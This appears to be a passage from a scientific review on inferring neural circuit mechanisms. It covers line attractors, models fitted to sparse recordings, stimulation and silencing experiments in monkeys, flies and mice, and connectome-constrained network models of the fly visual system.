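One circuit was a line attractor, the arrangement that Pagan and colleagues assumed in their rats. Its connections restore one pattern of activity as fast as it fades, so activity can rest anywhere along a line. J multiplies this pattern by a number, its eigenvalue λ, which equals 1. A pattern with eigenvalue λ lasts for about τ/|1 − λ|, so one with an eigenvalue of 0.99 lasts 100 times as long as the activity of an unconnected neuron.

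The other circuit was a feedforward chain, which stores a memory by passing activity from one pattern to the next. No pattern sustains itself, and every eigenvalue is zero. The memory lasts only until the activity reaches the end of the chain.

Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden dimensions to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both were line attractors. The usual measure of a line attractor is log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the fitted model's two longest time constants, and researchers have taken a value above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, which means that the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, but the real chain had no such pattern.

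The error arises because a five-dimensional model has too few steps for a long chain, so it can reproduce a long memory only with a self-sustaining pattern. Qian and colleagues proved that, for circuits driven by random noise, the fitted model approaches a perfect line attractor as the chain grows if the number of recorded neurons stays fixed, even with unlimited recording time. The same method recovers the true connections when the recordings cover every neuron.

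The problem also occurs in nonlinear circuits, where four different fitting methods all produced dynamics that the real circuit lacked, such as activity that cycled for ever. Adding extra units to the model to stand in for the unrecorded neurons did not remove the errors. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) reports that even if researchers knew the equations that govern a circuit, a reconstruction of its hidden activity from a very sparse sample of neurons could be very inaccurate.

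True line attractors, by contrast, were correctly identified even from 5% of the neurons. So in these simulations, finding a line attractor was weak evidence that the circuit had one, while failing to find one would have been better evidence that it did not. Researchers have used fits of this kind to propose line attractors in living animals, including one in the hypothalamus that is said to encode an aggressive state. Qian and colleagues show that a good fit to a partial recording cannot establish these proposals, but they do not show that the proposals are wrong. They recommend disturbing the activity directly, because the effect of a push along the line should persist in a line attractor but die out in a chain. They leave open how precisely an experimenter would have to aim the push.

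### A simulated fish

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) point out in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* that computer chips and standard artificial networks both differ fundamentally from nervous tissue. They instead used a simulated zebrafish larva with a body, water to swim in and a visual circuit based on experiments with real fish. Larvae turn and swim to follow the movement of their surroundings, which helps them hold their position. In the simulation, signals about movement pass through an early and a late stage of a visual area called the pretectum, then on to command neurons that control swimming and turning. The modelled part of the circuit has only 36 units: 8 in the early stage, 24 in the late stage and 4 command units.

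The fish saw four combinations of moving stripes. The researchers used three to build and test models and held back the fourth as a new stimulus. Each model predicted activity step by step over the next 256 milliseconds from the current activity, the incoming visual signals and whether the fish was swimming. A language model wrote and revised candidate models as computer programs, guided by how well each predicted responses to the three familiar stimuli.

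The best program predicted these responses almost ten times as accurately as standard forecasting methods. Lueckmann and colleagues then ran a second search in which they told the language model which connections exist in the circuit, but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. The table compares the results. Activity ranges from 0 to 1, and the first two rows give the average size of the prediction errors. For the third row, the researchers calculated how a small change in each unit would affect every other unit at the next step, then measured how much these effects differed from those in the real circuit.

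| Error | Best program, no wiring given | Best program, wiring given | Median of top 50, no wiring given | Median of top 50, wiring given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| New stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00027 | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
| Influences between units | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |

Without the wiring, the best program's error was about 2,800 times as large on the new stimulus as on the familiar ones. In the simulated fish, units in the late stage respond to the current activity of the early stage and have no memory of their own. The program had learned to predict the late stage's activity largely from that stage's past activity, which worked well enough on the familiar stimuli but failed when the movement changed.

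The program that had the wiring recovered the pattern and relative strengths of excitation and inhibition between the two stages. When the researchers set every unit to its maximum and watched the activity settle, that program also behaved correctly, whereas the other produced oscillations that do not occur in the fish.

This result strongly supports using wiring diagrams, but the language model received more than a wiring diagram. Its instructions also specified which visual signal drives each early unit, that late units depend only on the current activity of the early stage, and that swimming acts as a switch on how the early units update. A map of a real brain would not supply all of this. The instructions also ruled out the shortcut that had misled the first search. Recovering the signs and strengths of the connections is more impressive, because the instructions did not include them.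 The researchers could also observe all 36 units without noise, which avoids the problem that Qian and colleagues found.

### Recovering a state without its dynamics

The fish example shows that a model can predict activity well with the wrong connections. A model can even contain the right hidden variables but have the wrong rules for how they change. A system's state is the set of values its variables have at one moment, and its dynamics are the rules by which those values change. Buller's definition of a shared mechanism requires both state and dynamics to match, but decoding a variable from a model's activity tests only whether the states correspond.

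Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested the two separately on the most famous model of a neuron. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how the squid's giant axon produces a spike. They used three hidden variables, n, m and h, to describe how readily potassium and sodium pass through the membrane. Each variable moves towards a level that depends on the voltage V. For m, the fastest of the three, the equation is

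dm/dt = (m∞(V) − m) / τₘ(V),

where m∞ is the level it moves towards and τₘ determines how quickly it gets there.

Zang and colleagues trained networks on simulated recordings of current and voltage, without showing them the hidden variables n, m and h. In some recordings the experimenter sets the current and measures the voltage. In others, called voltage clamp, the experimenter does the reverse. After training, the researchers fitted a decoder to read n, m and h from a network's internal state and the voltage. Under voltage clamp, the decoder recovered m with an R² of 0.992 to 0.994, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

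The researchers then used the decoder to convert the network's own rate of change into a rate of change for m, and compared this with the rate given by the Hodgkin-Huxley equation at the same moments. The R² fell to 0.27 for networks with three hidden dimensions, 0.30 for five and 0.11 for six. Much higher scores were possible. When Zang and colleagues rewrote the true equations in different variables and ran the same analysis, the R² was 0.995 for one version and 0.970 for another.

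The decoder scored high partly because it could use the voltage, which the experimenter had supplied. Under voltage clamp, m follows the voltage so closely that the voltage alone predicts it with an R² of 0.976. Adding the network's internal state removed about 70% of the remaining error.

Another part is that a small error in a fast variable implies a large error in its rate of change. If the decoded value of m is too high by e, the Hodgkin-Huxley equation gives a rate that is wrong by −e/τₘ. With a τₘ of 0.1 milliseconds, for example, an error of 0.01 in m becomes an error of 0.1 per millisecond in its rate. The total error in the dynamics is

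(decoded rate − correct rate at the decoded m) − e/τₘ.

The two terms can cancel or add up, so networks with almost identical scores for their states can differ greatly in their dynamics.

Networks of other designs had the same weakness. S4D, the best of them at predicting the recordings, had an R² of 0.993 for the value of m but only 0.41 for its rate of change. These results all come from one simulated neuron with fixed properties. The dynamics score also depends on both the network and the decoder, so a poor decoder could partly explain the low score, although larger decoders did not close the gap.

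### What helped to recover the mechanism

Tests under new conditions revealed many of the errors that tests under familiar conditions had missed. With three hidden dimensions, the decoders in the Hodgkin-Huxley study recovered n, m and h with an average R² of 0.995 on new recordings of the kinds used to train the networks, but only 0.38 on other kinds. However, good predictions under new conditions do not guarantee the right mechanism. Among the fish programs that had no wiring information, the median error on the new stimulus was about a seventeenth of the best predictor's, yet the median error in the influences between units was almost as bad. Evidently, many wrong circuits could still predict the responses to a single new stimulus.

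Recovery also depended on knowing the system's inputs. Lueckmann and colleagues ran the fish's true circuit without its visual input and found that it predicted activity worse than a simple average of recent activity. Without input, the circuit's activity dies away, while in the fish the moving stripes keep it going. Anyone who judged models by prediction alone would have rejected the correct one. When the researchers restored the input, the circuit's prediction error fell to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. A real fish would also respond to smells, sounds and touch, which the experimenter may not have recorded.

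Zang and colleagues found a similar effect with a method that searches for simple equations. They gave one version the current or voltage the experimenter had imposed and withheld it from another. Both versions recovered the hidden variables about equally well under new conditions, with an R² of about 0.74, so a test of those variables alone would not have shown which version was better. For the dynamics, the version given the input scored 0.75 and the other 0.39.

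Structural constraints help only if they are true. Information about the wiring ruled out the fish program's shortcut, but assuming a few hidden dimensions made Qian and colleagues' chain look like a line attractor. Researchers commonly choose the smallest number of dimensions that accounts for most of the recorded activity. For the two memory circuits, this rule would have selected at most two, which is too few for a long chain. A wiring diagram is safer in this respect because it comes from anatomy, not from the activity that the model has to explain.

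Interventions can separate explanations that fit the same recordings, but even complete control over a system is not enough without a specific hypothesis to test. Jonas and Kording could disable any transistor in the chip, but they learned little because they had no such hypothesis about its circuit. If they had suspected that the circuit contained an adder, they could have looked for one.

*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which models fitted to recordings with interventions can recover a system's hidden state, except for shifts, rotations and stretches of its coordinates. One condition is that different hidden states must produce different activity at the recording sites, apart from noise. A sparse sample of neurons may not meet this condition. The paper also applies such models to recordings from inside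 the human brain during electrical stimulation.

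## Decoding and perturbing activity in living brains

Qian and colleagues recommended disturbing a circuit's activity directly to tell a line attractor from a chain. Experimenters have disturbed activity in living brains for decades. These experiments can show whether a recorded signal matters to the animal's behaviour, and a few have also tested a detailed proposal about how a circuit works.

### Why a readable variable may not be a used one

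Neuroscientists often start by training a decoder to predict a variable, such as the animal's coming choice, from an area's activity. If the decoder works on new trials, the area carries information about that variable, but it doesn't necessarily compute it. Everything an animal recognises by sight is in principle decodable from the output of its retina, yet nobody thinks the retina recognises objects. Researchers therefore usually use linear decoders, which can't do much of the computing themselves.

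Even a linear decoder can pick up a signal that reached an area after the important computation happened elsewhere. In mice, *Distributed context-dependent choice information in mouse posterior cortex* reports signals about the coming choice across much of the back of the cortex, even in V1. The signals appeared after the stimulus, and the paper suggests that they are feedback from areas that help make the decision. A decoder trained on V1 could therefore predict the choice even if it was made elsewhere. Probes of artificial networks have the same problem.

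For single neurons, physiologists use a measure called choice probability. They show an animal the same ambiguous stimulus many times and sort the trials by what it chose. If r₁ is the neuron's response on a random trial with one choice and r₂ its response on a random trial with the other, then

choice probability = P(r₁ > r₂),

where r₁ comes from trials on which the animal chose the option that the neuron favours. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's activity has no relation to the choice, and 1 means it predicts the choice perfectly. Because the stimulus is the same on every trial, it cannot explain the relation, but feedback from the decision still can.

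### Stimulating area MT

Two sets of experiments in which monkeys judged motion show how misleading such correlations can be. In the standard task, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which move together while the rest move at random. The monkey then reports the direction of motion by looking at one of two targets. More than 90% of the neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) of the visual cortex respond best to motion in a particular direction.

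*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes three kinds of evidence that monkeys use these neurons. When the researchers destroyed two or three square millimetres of MT with a toxin, the monkey needed three to eight times as many coherent dots to judge the direction. The impairment was limited to the opposite half of the visual field, where the monkey could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before. The researchers also recorded from 60 MT neurons and calculated how well an observer could judge the direction by comparing one neuron's response with that of an imaginary neuron that preferred the opposite direction. For 76% of the neurons, this observer's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's.

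MT was therefore necessary for normal performance, and its neurons carried enough information to support it. But these findings didn't rule out the extreme possibility, considered by Newsome and colleagues, that MT supplied only a general drive to another area, where the monkey's judgement depended on different signals about direction.

Salzman, Britten and Newsome tested this in 1990 by stimulating MT electrically. If the monkey's judgement depends on the direction signals in MT, extra activity in neurons that prefer upward motion should make it report upward motion more often. The test was possible because neighbouring MT neurons prefer similar directions. The researchers used a weak current that should directly excite only cells within about 0.085 millimetres of the electrode tip, and applied it on a random half of the trials for as long as the dots were visible.

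Stimulation significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of the 62 sites tested in three monkeys, and at 29 of these the shift was towards the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. The effect equalled that of adding 7.7% coherent dots to the display in one experiment and 20.1% in another.

A bias toward one eye movement is unlikely to explain the current's effect, because the preferred direction and the positions of the targets varied widely from site to site, with no consistent relation to any one eye movement. In one case, the researchers stimulated two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart whose neurons preferred opposite directions, and the monkey's choices also shifted in opposite directions. The effect mostly or entirely disappeared when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered.

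This is strong evidence because the hypothesis predicted the direction of the change at each site. Almost any disturbance of the brain might make an animal worse at a task, but few would bias its reports towards the direction the nearby cells prefer.

### Silencing area LIP

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) seemed an even better candidate for a role in the decision. Its neurons fire when a monkey plans to look at a particular place. During the motion task, their firing rises or falls gradually, and does so faster when the motion is stronger. Neurons that add up evidence from MT should behave this way, and many researchers thought that LIP either did the adding or reflected it.

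*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared MT and LIP in the same task. The average choice probability was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so LIP activity was much more closely related to the decision. The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences cell bodies but not the fibres passing between them, and used electrodes next to the needle to confirm that the neurons had stopped firing.

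Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by an average of 68.5% over six sessions. Performance recovered when the researchers moved the dots outside the affected part of the visual field, so the monkeys had not just become drowsy. With LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by only 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was not statistically significant, and the monkeys showed no bias towards either target. They also did not give more weight to early or late motion, as they might have if their running total had begun to leak.

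The drug did affect behaviour in another task. When the monkeys could freely choose either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced LIP about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP does not seem critical for computing these decisions, and that its activity may reflect feedback or be a by-product of long training.

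Other areas might have compensated for LIP while it was silenced. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this within and across sessions and found none. They also ran six sessions with both targets on the side that the silenced LIP represented, to limit compensation by the other hemisphere, and again saw no clear effect.

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues did find compensation. They first mapped the LIP neurons that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, then silenced about one and a half times the volume that Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials after the silencing, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often.

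The bias usually shrank over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by 500, although recordings showed that the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. In a simple test at the end, two monkeys could choose between treats on either side and still strongly favoured the unaffected side, so they had evidently recovered on the practised task while the drug was still working.

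Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier study silenced too few of the relevant neurons, so the rest could take over more quickly. Their result shows that LIP can affect these choices, but it is weaker support for the idea that LIP adds up the evidence. Silencing LIP consistently biased the monkeys against one side but did not consistently change their sensitivity to the stimulus. Partial neglect of one side of space would produce the same bias. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere also represents evidence for both options, so silencing only one hemisphere's LIP may not be able to settle the question.

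Recording from one brain area while silencing another can show more about how the two work together. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* describes recordings from LIP before and after researchers silenced the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to control eye movements. After the silencing, LIP activity built up for longer before each decision and reached a level about 28% higher. This suggests that the mechanism that ends the decision lies downstream of LIP. A 2026 study, *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, measured choice probability before and after silencing local neurons. It separates signals that help to cause a choice from those that do not, and reports that the two kinds appear in different frequency bands of the local electrical activity.

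### A ring of neurons in the fly

The experiments on MT and LIP tested whether an area contributes to a decision. Research on how fruit flies track their heading has tested a proposed mechanism more directly. E-PG neurons, also called compass neurons, form a ring in the fly's brain. One patch of the ring is active at a time, and this "bump" moves around the ring as the fly's view turns. The bump persists in darkness.

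Theorists had long proposed that such a system works as a ring attractor, like a line attractor with its ends joined. Neurons close together on the ring excite one another and inhibit the rest, so one bump of activity can sustain itself anywhere on the ring, but two cannot coexist. But a recording of the bump could also be explained by each neuron holding its own activity for a while, or by the compass neurons copying a bump that another circuit maintains.

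Kim, Rouault and colleagues tested these possibilities in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017). They used flies whose compass neurons glowed when active and could be switched on with light. While a fly flew on a tether, the researchers aimed a laser at one part of the ring and created an artificial bump. As it grew, the natural bump faded. When they turned the laser off, the new bump settled at a natural size and either stayed in place for several seconds or slowly drifted. The compass neurons were therefore part of the circuit that maintained the heading signal, since altering a mere copy of the signal would not have changed the original.

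Kim and colleagues saw the bump drift gradually to neighbouring locations in darkness, as it should in a ring attractor. This helped to rule out another design, a simple winner-take-all circuit, in which every location competes equally with every other and the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away.

They then compared two kinds of ring attractor. In the "global" model, the influence between two neurons follows a cosine curve around the whole ring. In the "local" model, neurons excite only their near neighbours, and inhibition is equally strong everywhere. Both models could produce a bump of the right width that lasted in darkness. But the global model predicted that a narrow input would have to be stronger to make the bump jump farther, while the local model predicted that the distance would make no difference.

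Kim and colleagues created a bump with the laser, then lit a second spot either 90° or 180° away and increased the power until the bump jumped. The power needed did not differ significantly between the two distances (p = 0.10). This result alone modestly supports the local model, because a larger experiment might have found a difference. The strength of the input is better evidence. The researchers estimated it from the size of the bumps the laser produced, and it matched the threshold in the local model but was too weak for the global one. Models between the two extremes also needed narrow excitation to reproduce the jumps.

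The experiment measured the net influence of compass neurons on one another, which may pass through other cells. Several wiring patterns could produce the same influence. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the corresponding circuits in flies and locusts and found that both could work as ring attractors, although their connections differ. The fly's circuit followed changes of heading faster, while the locust's was less affected by noise. When *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* was written, nobody had managed to measure the connections between the corresponding neurons in mammals, so the evidence for a ring attractor there was less complete.

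### A line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus

The hypothalamic line attractor that Qian and colleagues questioned has since undergone a similar test. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* fitted models to recordings from male mice that met other mice. The models had one slowly changing dimension of activity, and the paper suggested that position along it represents how aggressive the mouse is. Because the study recorded from the neurons without perturbing them, the slow change could have come from another brain region or from a gradual change in what the mouse sensed.

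In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) wanted to activate chosen neurons with light, which required holding the mouse's head still. A mouse held this way cannot fight, but many of the neurons that are active when it fights are also active when it watches other mice fight. The researchers recorded these neurons as a mouse watched, and fitted a model with two dimensions. Activity decayed slowly along the first, x₁, and quickly along the second, x₂. For each dimension, they chose the five neurons that contributed most and could be activated reliably. Then they removed the fighting mice, so that the sight of a fight could not drive the activity.

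The model predicted that if researchers activated x₁ neurons several times, activity would start from a higher level at each pulse than at the last, because the activity from earlier pulses would not have faded. The effects of pulses to x₂ neurons would not accumulate.

Each pulse lasted two seconds, with a 20-second gap before the next. In eight mice, pulses to five x₁ neurons raised the activity of the wider x₁ population in steps, and the activity did not return to its starting level between pulses. The steps stopped after the third pulse, which suggests the line has an end. In seven mice, pulses to x₂ neurons produced brief responses that faded during the gaps. When the researchers moved the activity along the line with x₁ pulses and then stimulated x₂ neurons, the activity briefly left the line and returned to its new position, not its original one. Stimulating random neurons outside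 both groups had no effect along either dimension.

The x₁ population still added up the pulses when Vinograd and colleagues left out the targeted cells and everything within 0.05 millimetres of them, which makes it less likely that the result came from light spilling onto neighbouring cells. They also activated single x₁ neurons and found that this excited other x₁ neurons but had little effect on x₂ neurons. In mice whose x₁ neurons excited each other more strongly, activity along the line also decayed more slowly while the mouse watched a fight (r² = 0.87, in eight mice). The strength of this excitation was unrelated to how fast activity rose, which suggests that the rise depends partly on input from elsewhere.

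Most models of line attractors hold activity in place with fast excitatory synapses, whose strengths need precise tuning. In Vinograd and colleagues' simulations, networks with only fast synapses could not hold activity for as long as the mice did. The networks that succeeded combined slow chemical signals, lasting about 20 seconds, with excitation among the x₁ cells and fast inhibition. A line attractor therefore describes how the population behaves, and several arrangements of cells and chemicals might produce that behavior.

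These results resolve the worry that the region merely inherits its slow activity from elsewhere, but they don't exclude every alternative. A chain that took longer than 20 seconds to pass activity along could also add up successive pulses. The results are also weaker evidence about aggression than the paper's title implies. Activating the neurons did not visibly change the restrained mice's behaviour, so the link to an aggressive state still rests mainly on correlations between neural activity and behaviour.

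### Asking network models to predict an intervention

The fly and mouse experiments tested models of small circuits with only a few variables. The image-recognition networks that score well on brain data have far more parts, but researchers can also use them to plan experiments. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used an encoding model built on such a network to control neurons in macaque V4. They adjusted images until the model's predicted response at a recording site was as high as possible. By showing these images to the monkeys, they could push activity at chosen sites above its natural range. They could also control sites partly independently, even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the visual field.

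This is a harder test than predicting responses to more photographs, because the synthesised images are unlike the ones used to fit the model. It resembles Golan and colleagues' test with controversial stimuli, which compared models with human judgements rather than neural responses. But the experimenters changed what the monkey saw and did not intervene inside its brain.

Stimulating or silencing cells tests how they affect behavior, which an encoding model alone can't predict. If some units in a network matched the activity of IT neurons perfectly but had no effect on the network's answer, they would still earn a high brain score. But if stimulating those neurons changed what the monkey reported, the network would misrepresent their role.

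The units of an ordinary network have no positions in space, so researchers can't use it to predict which units an electrode would affect. If the units are laid out on a sheet, a researcher can excite or silence those around one point and see how the network's answers change. In 2024, Schrimpf, McGrath, Margalit and DiCarlo used such networks to investigate how interventions in IT affect monkeys' behaviour. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues report that electrical stimulation guided by a model steered what monkeys did in a visual task.

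### How perturbations can mislead

Perturbation experiments can produce false positives as well as false negatives. If an area normally excites its neighbours, silencing it may disrupt them too, and the animal may lose an ability that depends on the neighbours rather than on the area itself. Jeurissen and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Otchy and colleagues as evidence that an animal can lose a function that the silenced tissue doesn't perform. Electrical stimulation can also spread, because current excites fibres as well as cell bodies, and signals can travel backwards along a fibre to the area where the fibre originates.

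Changes in behaviour after a permanent injury can be equally hard to interpret. The monkeys with small lesions in MT returned to normal within a week, with daily practice, so someone who tested them only after a month might have concluded that MT was irrelevant. Another monkey, which lost all of MT in one hemisphere, improved but never recovered fully. Faster methods help, but Jeurissen and colleagues mention evidence that monkeys can compensate for light-driven suppression of MT within a single trial.

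Redundancy can hide an area's role even without recovery. If either of two areas can do a job alone, silencing one at a time will make both look unnecessary. Silencing them together would reveal their role, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of areas.

Another difficulty is that a perturbation can put the brain into a state it never normally enters. In the MT experiments, the current delivered 200 pulses a second to a cluster of cells, regardless of how those cells would have responded to the dots. The monkeys' choices shifted in the direction the hypothesis predicted, but the size of the shift may be poor evidence of how the cells work in normal vision. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by studying the artificial bump after it had settled to its natural size. Vinograd and colleagues checked that the neurons they activated were about as active as when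 the mouse watched a fight.

Other precautions depend on the suspected problem. Recording near the injection can confirm that the cells are silent, and recording further away can reveal wider disruption. If the brain is likely to compensate, the first trials matter most, and averaging over a whole session can hide the effect. Testing a control task or an unaffected part of the visual field can rule out a general loss of alertness. Predicting precisely which cells should respond, in what direction and for how long makes an accidental match less likely.

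### Fitting models to stimulation data

Researchers usually compare the effects of stimulation with the predictions of a few models they already have in mind. A newer approach fits a model directly to recordings made during stimulation. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, by Hanna Tolle and colleagues, shows what such a fit can establish in principle. In their model, the hidden variables x change from one moment to the next according to

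x(t + 1) = m(t) ⊙ g(x(t)) + Bu(t) + noise,

where g is the unknown rule by which the variables influence one another, u is the stimulation, and B specifies which variables it reaches. The list m contains a 0 for each variable that the experimenter is stimulating at that moment and a 1 for each of the others, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A stimulated variable therefore takes its value from the experimenter, apart from noise, and stops depending on the past. The researchers call this a hard intervention.

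Under their assumptions, ordinary recordings can identify the hidden variables only up to a transformation x̂ = Mx + c, where the matrix M can mix the variables. For example, if a circuit keeps separate totals of evidence for left and right, the fitted model might instead contain their sum and their difference. It would predict the recordings as well as a model with separate totals, but would differ in which variables influence which.

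Hard interventions remove this freedom. When an experimenter takes control of the left total, it stops depending on its past, while the right total still depends on its own. A mixture of the two would still depend partly on the past, so it cannot be the controlled variable. Tolle and colleagues prove that if, for every pair of hidden variables, some intervention controls exactly one of them, M can only reorder the variables and change their scales. The proof also requires that the activity covers the full range of states and that some version of the fitted model describes the real system.

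They tested the method on three simulated accounts of how a brain makes a decision. In the first, activity is pulled towards a single resting state but follows the input. In the second, a line attractor adds up the evidence. In the third, activity falls into one of two stable states. These systems can produce recordings that look the same. With data from hard interventions, the method recovered the main features of all three, but a version that assumed linear dynamics merged the third system's two stable states into one.

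Real data provide a less direct test because nobody knows the true hidden variables. Tolle and colleagues used recordings from the prefrontal cortex of one macaque, stimulated at 12 sites, and from one person with epilepsy, stimulated at 50. They gave each model the activity before a pulse and had it predict what followed. The nonlinear model did better than the linear one in both cases. At a site in the human brain left out of training, the nonlinear model's predictions correlated with the recorded responses at 0.71, compared with 0.37 for the linear model. But this site was only 3.5 millimetres from one used in training, and the theory gives no guarantee for new sites.

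It is also unclear how closely a real pulse of current resembles a hard intervention, since the stimulated cells may still respond to their usual inputs. In simulations, the method tolerated some departures from a hard intervention, so a good prediction on real recordings is encouraging but does not show that the conditions of the proof hold.

The simulations suggest how to design better experiments. Recovery of the hidden variables improved from near chance with no interventions to nearly perfect with about 600. Varying the strength of the pulses helped most, and irregular timing also helped. Simulated experiments with fixed strength and regular timing did worst, yet most existing experiments use both and stimulate only a few sites. Fitted models are usually checked by how well they reproduce recordings they have access to, but this score stayed near its maximum even when the hidden variables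 were wrong. How well a model predicted a whole response from its starting point was a much better guide to whether it had recovered them.

An experimenter can also choose each pulse based on the responses so far. Müller, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics*, compared ways of doing this in simulated circuits of 100 neurons, including some that resemble Qian and colleagues' chain. The best method for these circuits needed an average of 19 pulses to match the accuracy of random stimulation after 1,000. It refits the model after each response and usually aims the next pulse at one of the most important patterns in the fitted model. The simulated experimenter could record every neuron, and both the circuits and the fitted models were linear, so a living brain would probably require many more pulses.

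## What a wiring diagram adds

Stimulating one neuron can show that it affects another, but not which connections carry the effect. A connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, shows the possible routes. It also rules out models that explain a recording with synapses the animal lacks. In the simulated zebrafish, the wiring and a few other facts about the circuit were enough to recover something close to the true mechanism, but maps of real brains leave more unknown.

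### What the map records and omits

To make a connectome, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice. The first complete connectome, published nearly 40 years ago, was of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* reports more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections in the map of an adult fruit fly's central brain.

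The images show which neurons form synapses with which, and how many. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) review what these maps leave out in *Connectomes*. The number of synapses only roughly indicates how strongly one cell affects another. Researchers can often predict a synapse's chemical transmitter from its appearance, but knowing the transmitter doesn't always tell them whether the synapse excites or inhibits. In flies, glutamate can do either, depending on the receiving cell's receptors. Maps of chemical synapses also omit the junctions through which current passes directly between cells. They don't show how quickly a cell responds, or how learning and the animal's state alter the circuit. These gaps matter because circuits with the same wiring can work differently, as the simulated crab circuits did.

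Wiring can still suggest what a circuit is for. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the fly's connections to predict that certain cells in its visual system respond to the orientation of edges, which would help the fly see shapes. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from living flies later confirmed the prediction. It was about what the cells respond to, which is easier to infer from anatomy than how their activity changes over time.

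### A model fly trained to see motion

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to fill in the missing properties by training. They built a network of 45,669 model neurons, each standing for a real neuron of one of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections taken from anatomy. The voltage V of neuron i follows

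τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + restᵢ + Σⱼ σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ Nᵢⱼ max(Vⱼ, 0) + light,

where the last term applies only to the eye's light receptors. The connectome supplies Nᵢⱼ, the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. Data on transmitters and receptors supply σᵢⱼ, which is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition. The unknowns are the neuron's response time τ, its resting voltage and the strength α of a single synapse. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all cells of one type share the same τ and resting voltage, and that all connections between the same two types share the same α. This left only 734 numbers to find.

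They found these numbers by training the network on film clips to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A small decoder produced the estimate from the model neurons' current activity alone, so the neurons themselves had to compare present and past images. The researchers trained 50 networks this way, without any recordings of neural activity.

They then compared the networks with 26 published studies of real flies. Many cells in the fly's visual system respond mainly to brightening or mainly to darkening. The median prediction of the 50 networks was right for all 32 cell types whose preference is known, and the network with the best task score was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that the main cells providing their input do not detect the direction of motion.

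Lappalainen and colleagues also tested networks with the real wiring but random values for the 734 unknowns. These networks still predicted preferences for brightening or darkening well, but they predicted direction preferences poorly. So the perfect score on 32 cell types mostly reflects the signed wiring diagram, while the predictions about motion also required training.

Training didn't lead all 50 networks to the same solution. In real flies, the T4c subtype prefers upward motion. The networks fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion or had no preference. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. Liu (2026) reports in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that a network that always reports no motion has an error of 5.77. The networks with T4c's direction reversed therefore improved on that baseline by only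 about 4% less than those with the correct direction. They also used a different mechanism, in which two cell types that inhibit T4 had swapped their responses to brightening and darkening.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) examined each of the 50 networks separately. Each network has four subtypes of T4 and four of T5, which makes 400 preferred directions. Only 190 were within 45° of the direction in real flies, compared with about 100 expected by chance. In the ten networks with the best task scores, 51 out of 80 were. Any single network is therefore a poor guide to the fly's mechanism, though this doesn't contradict the original results, which mostly describe medians or the best-performing group.

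Dhawan also silenced the output of every T4 and T5 cell and tested each network on eight clips of moving stripes. In 40 networks, the response survived on at most two clips, but in two networks it survived on six. The networks evidently depend on these cells to different degrees. The test can't show how much of the damage occurred inside the modelled circuit, because the decoder also reads T4 and T5 directly.

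Task scores might help researchers choose among the solutions. Lappalainen and colleagues found that networks with lower error had more realistic responses to motion (r = 0.60). But *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, which describes an attempt to retrain such networks, reports that similar task performance did not reliably identify the solutions that match experiments.

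### Adding a few recordings

Measuring one cell type can rule out many of these solutions. If a researcher keeps only the networks in which T4c prefers upward motion, as it does in the fly, the two inhibitory cell types in the remaining networks respond correctly too.

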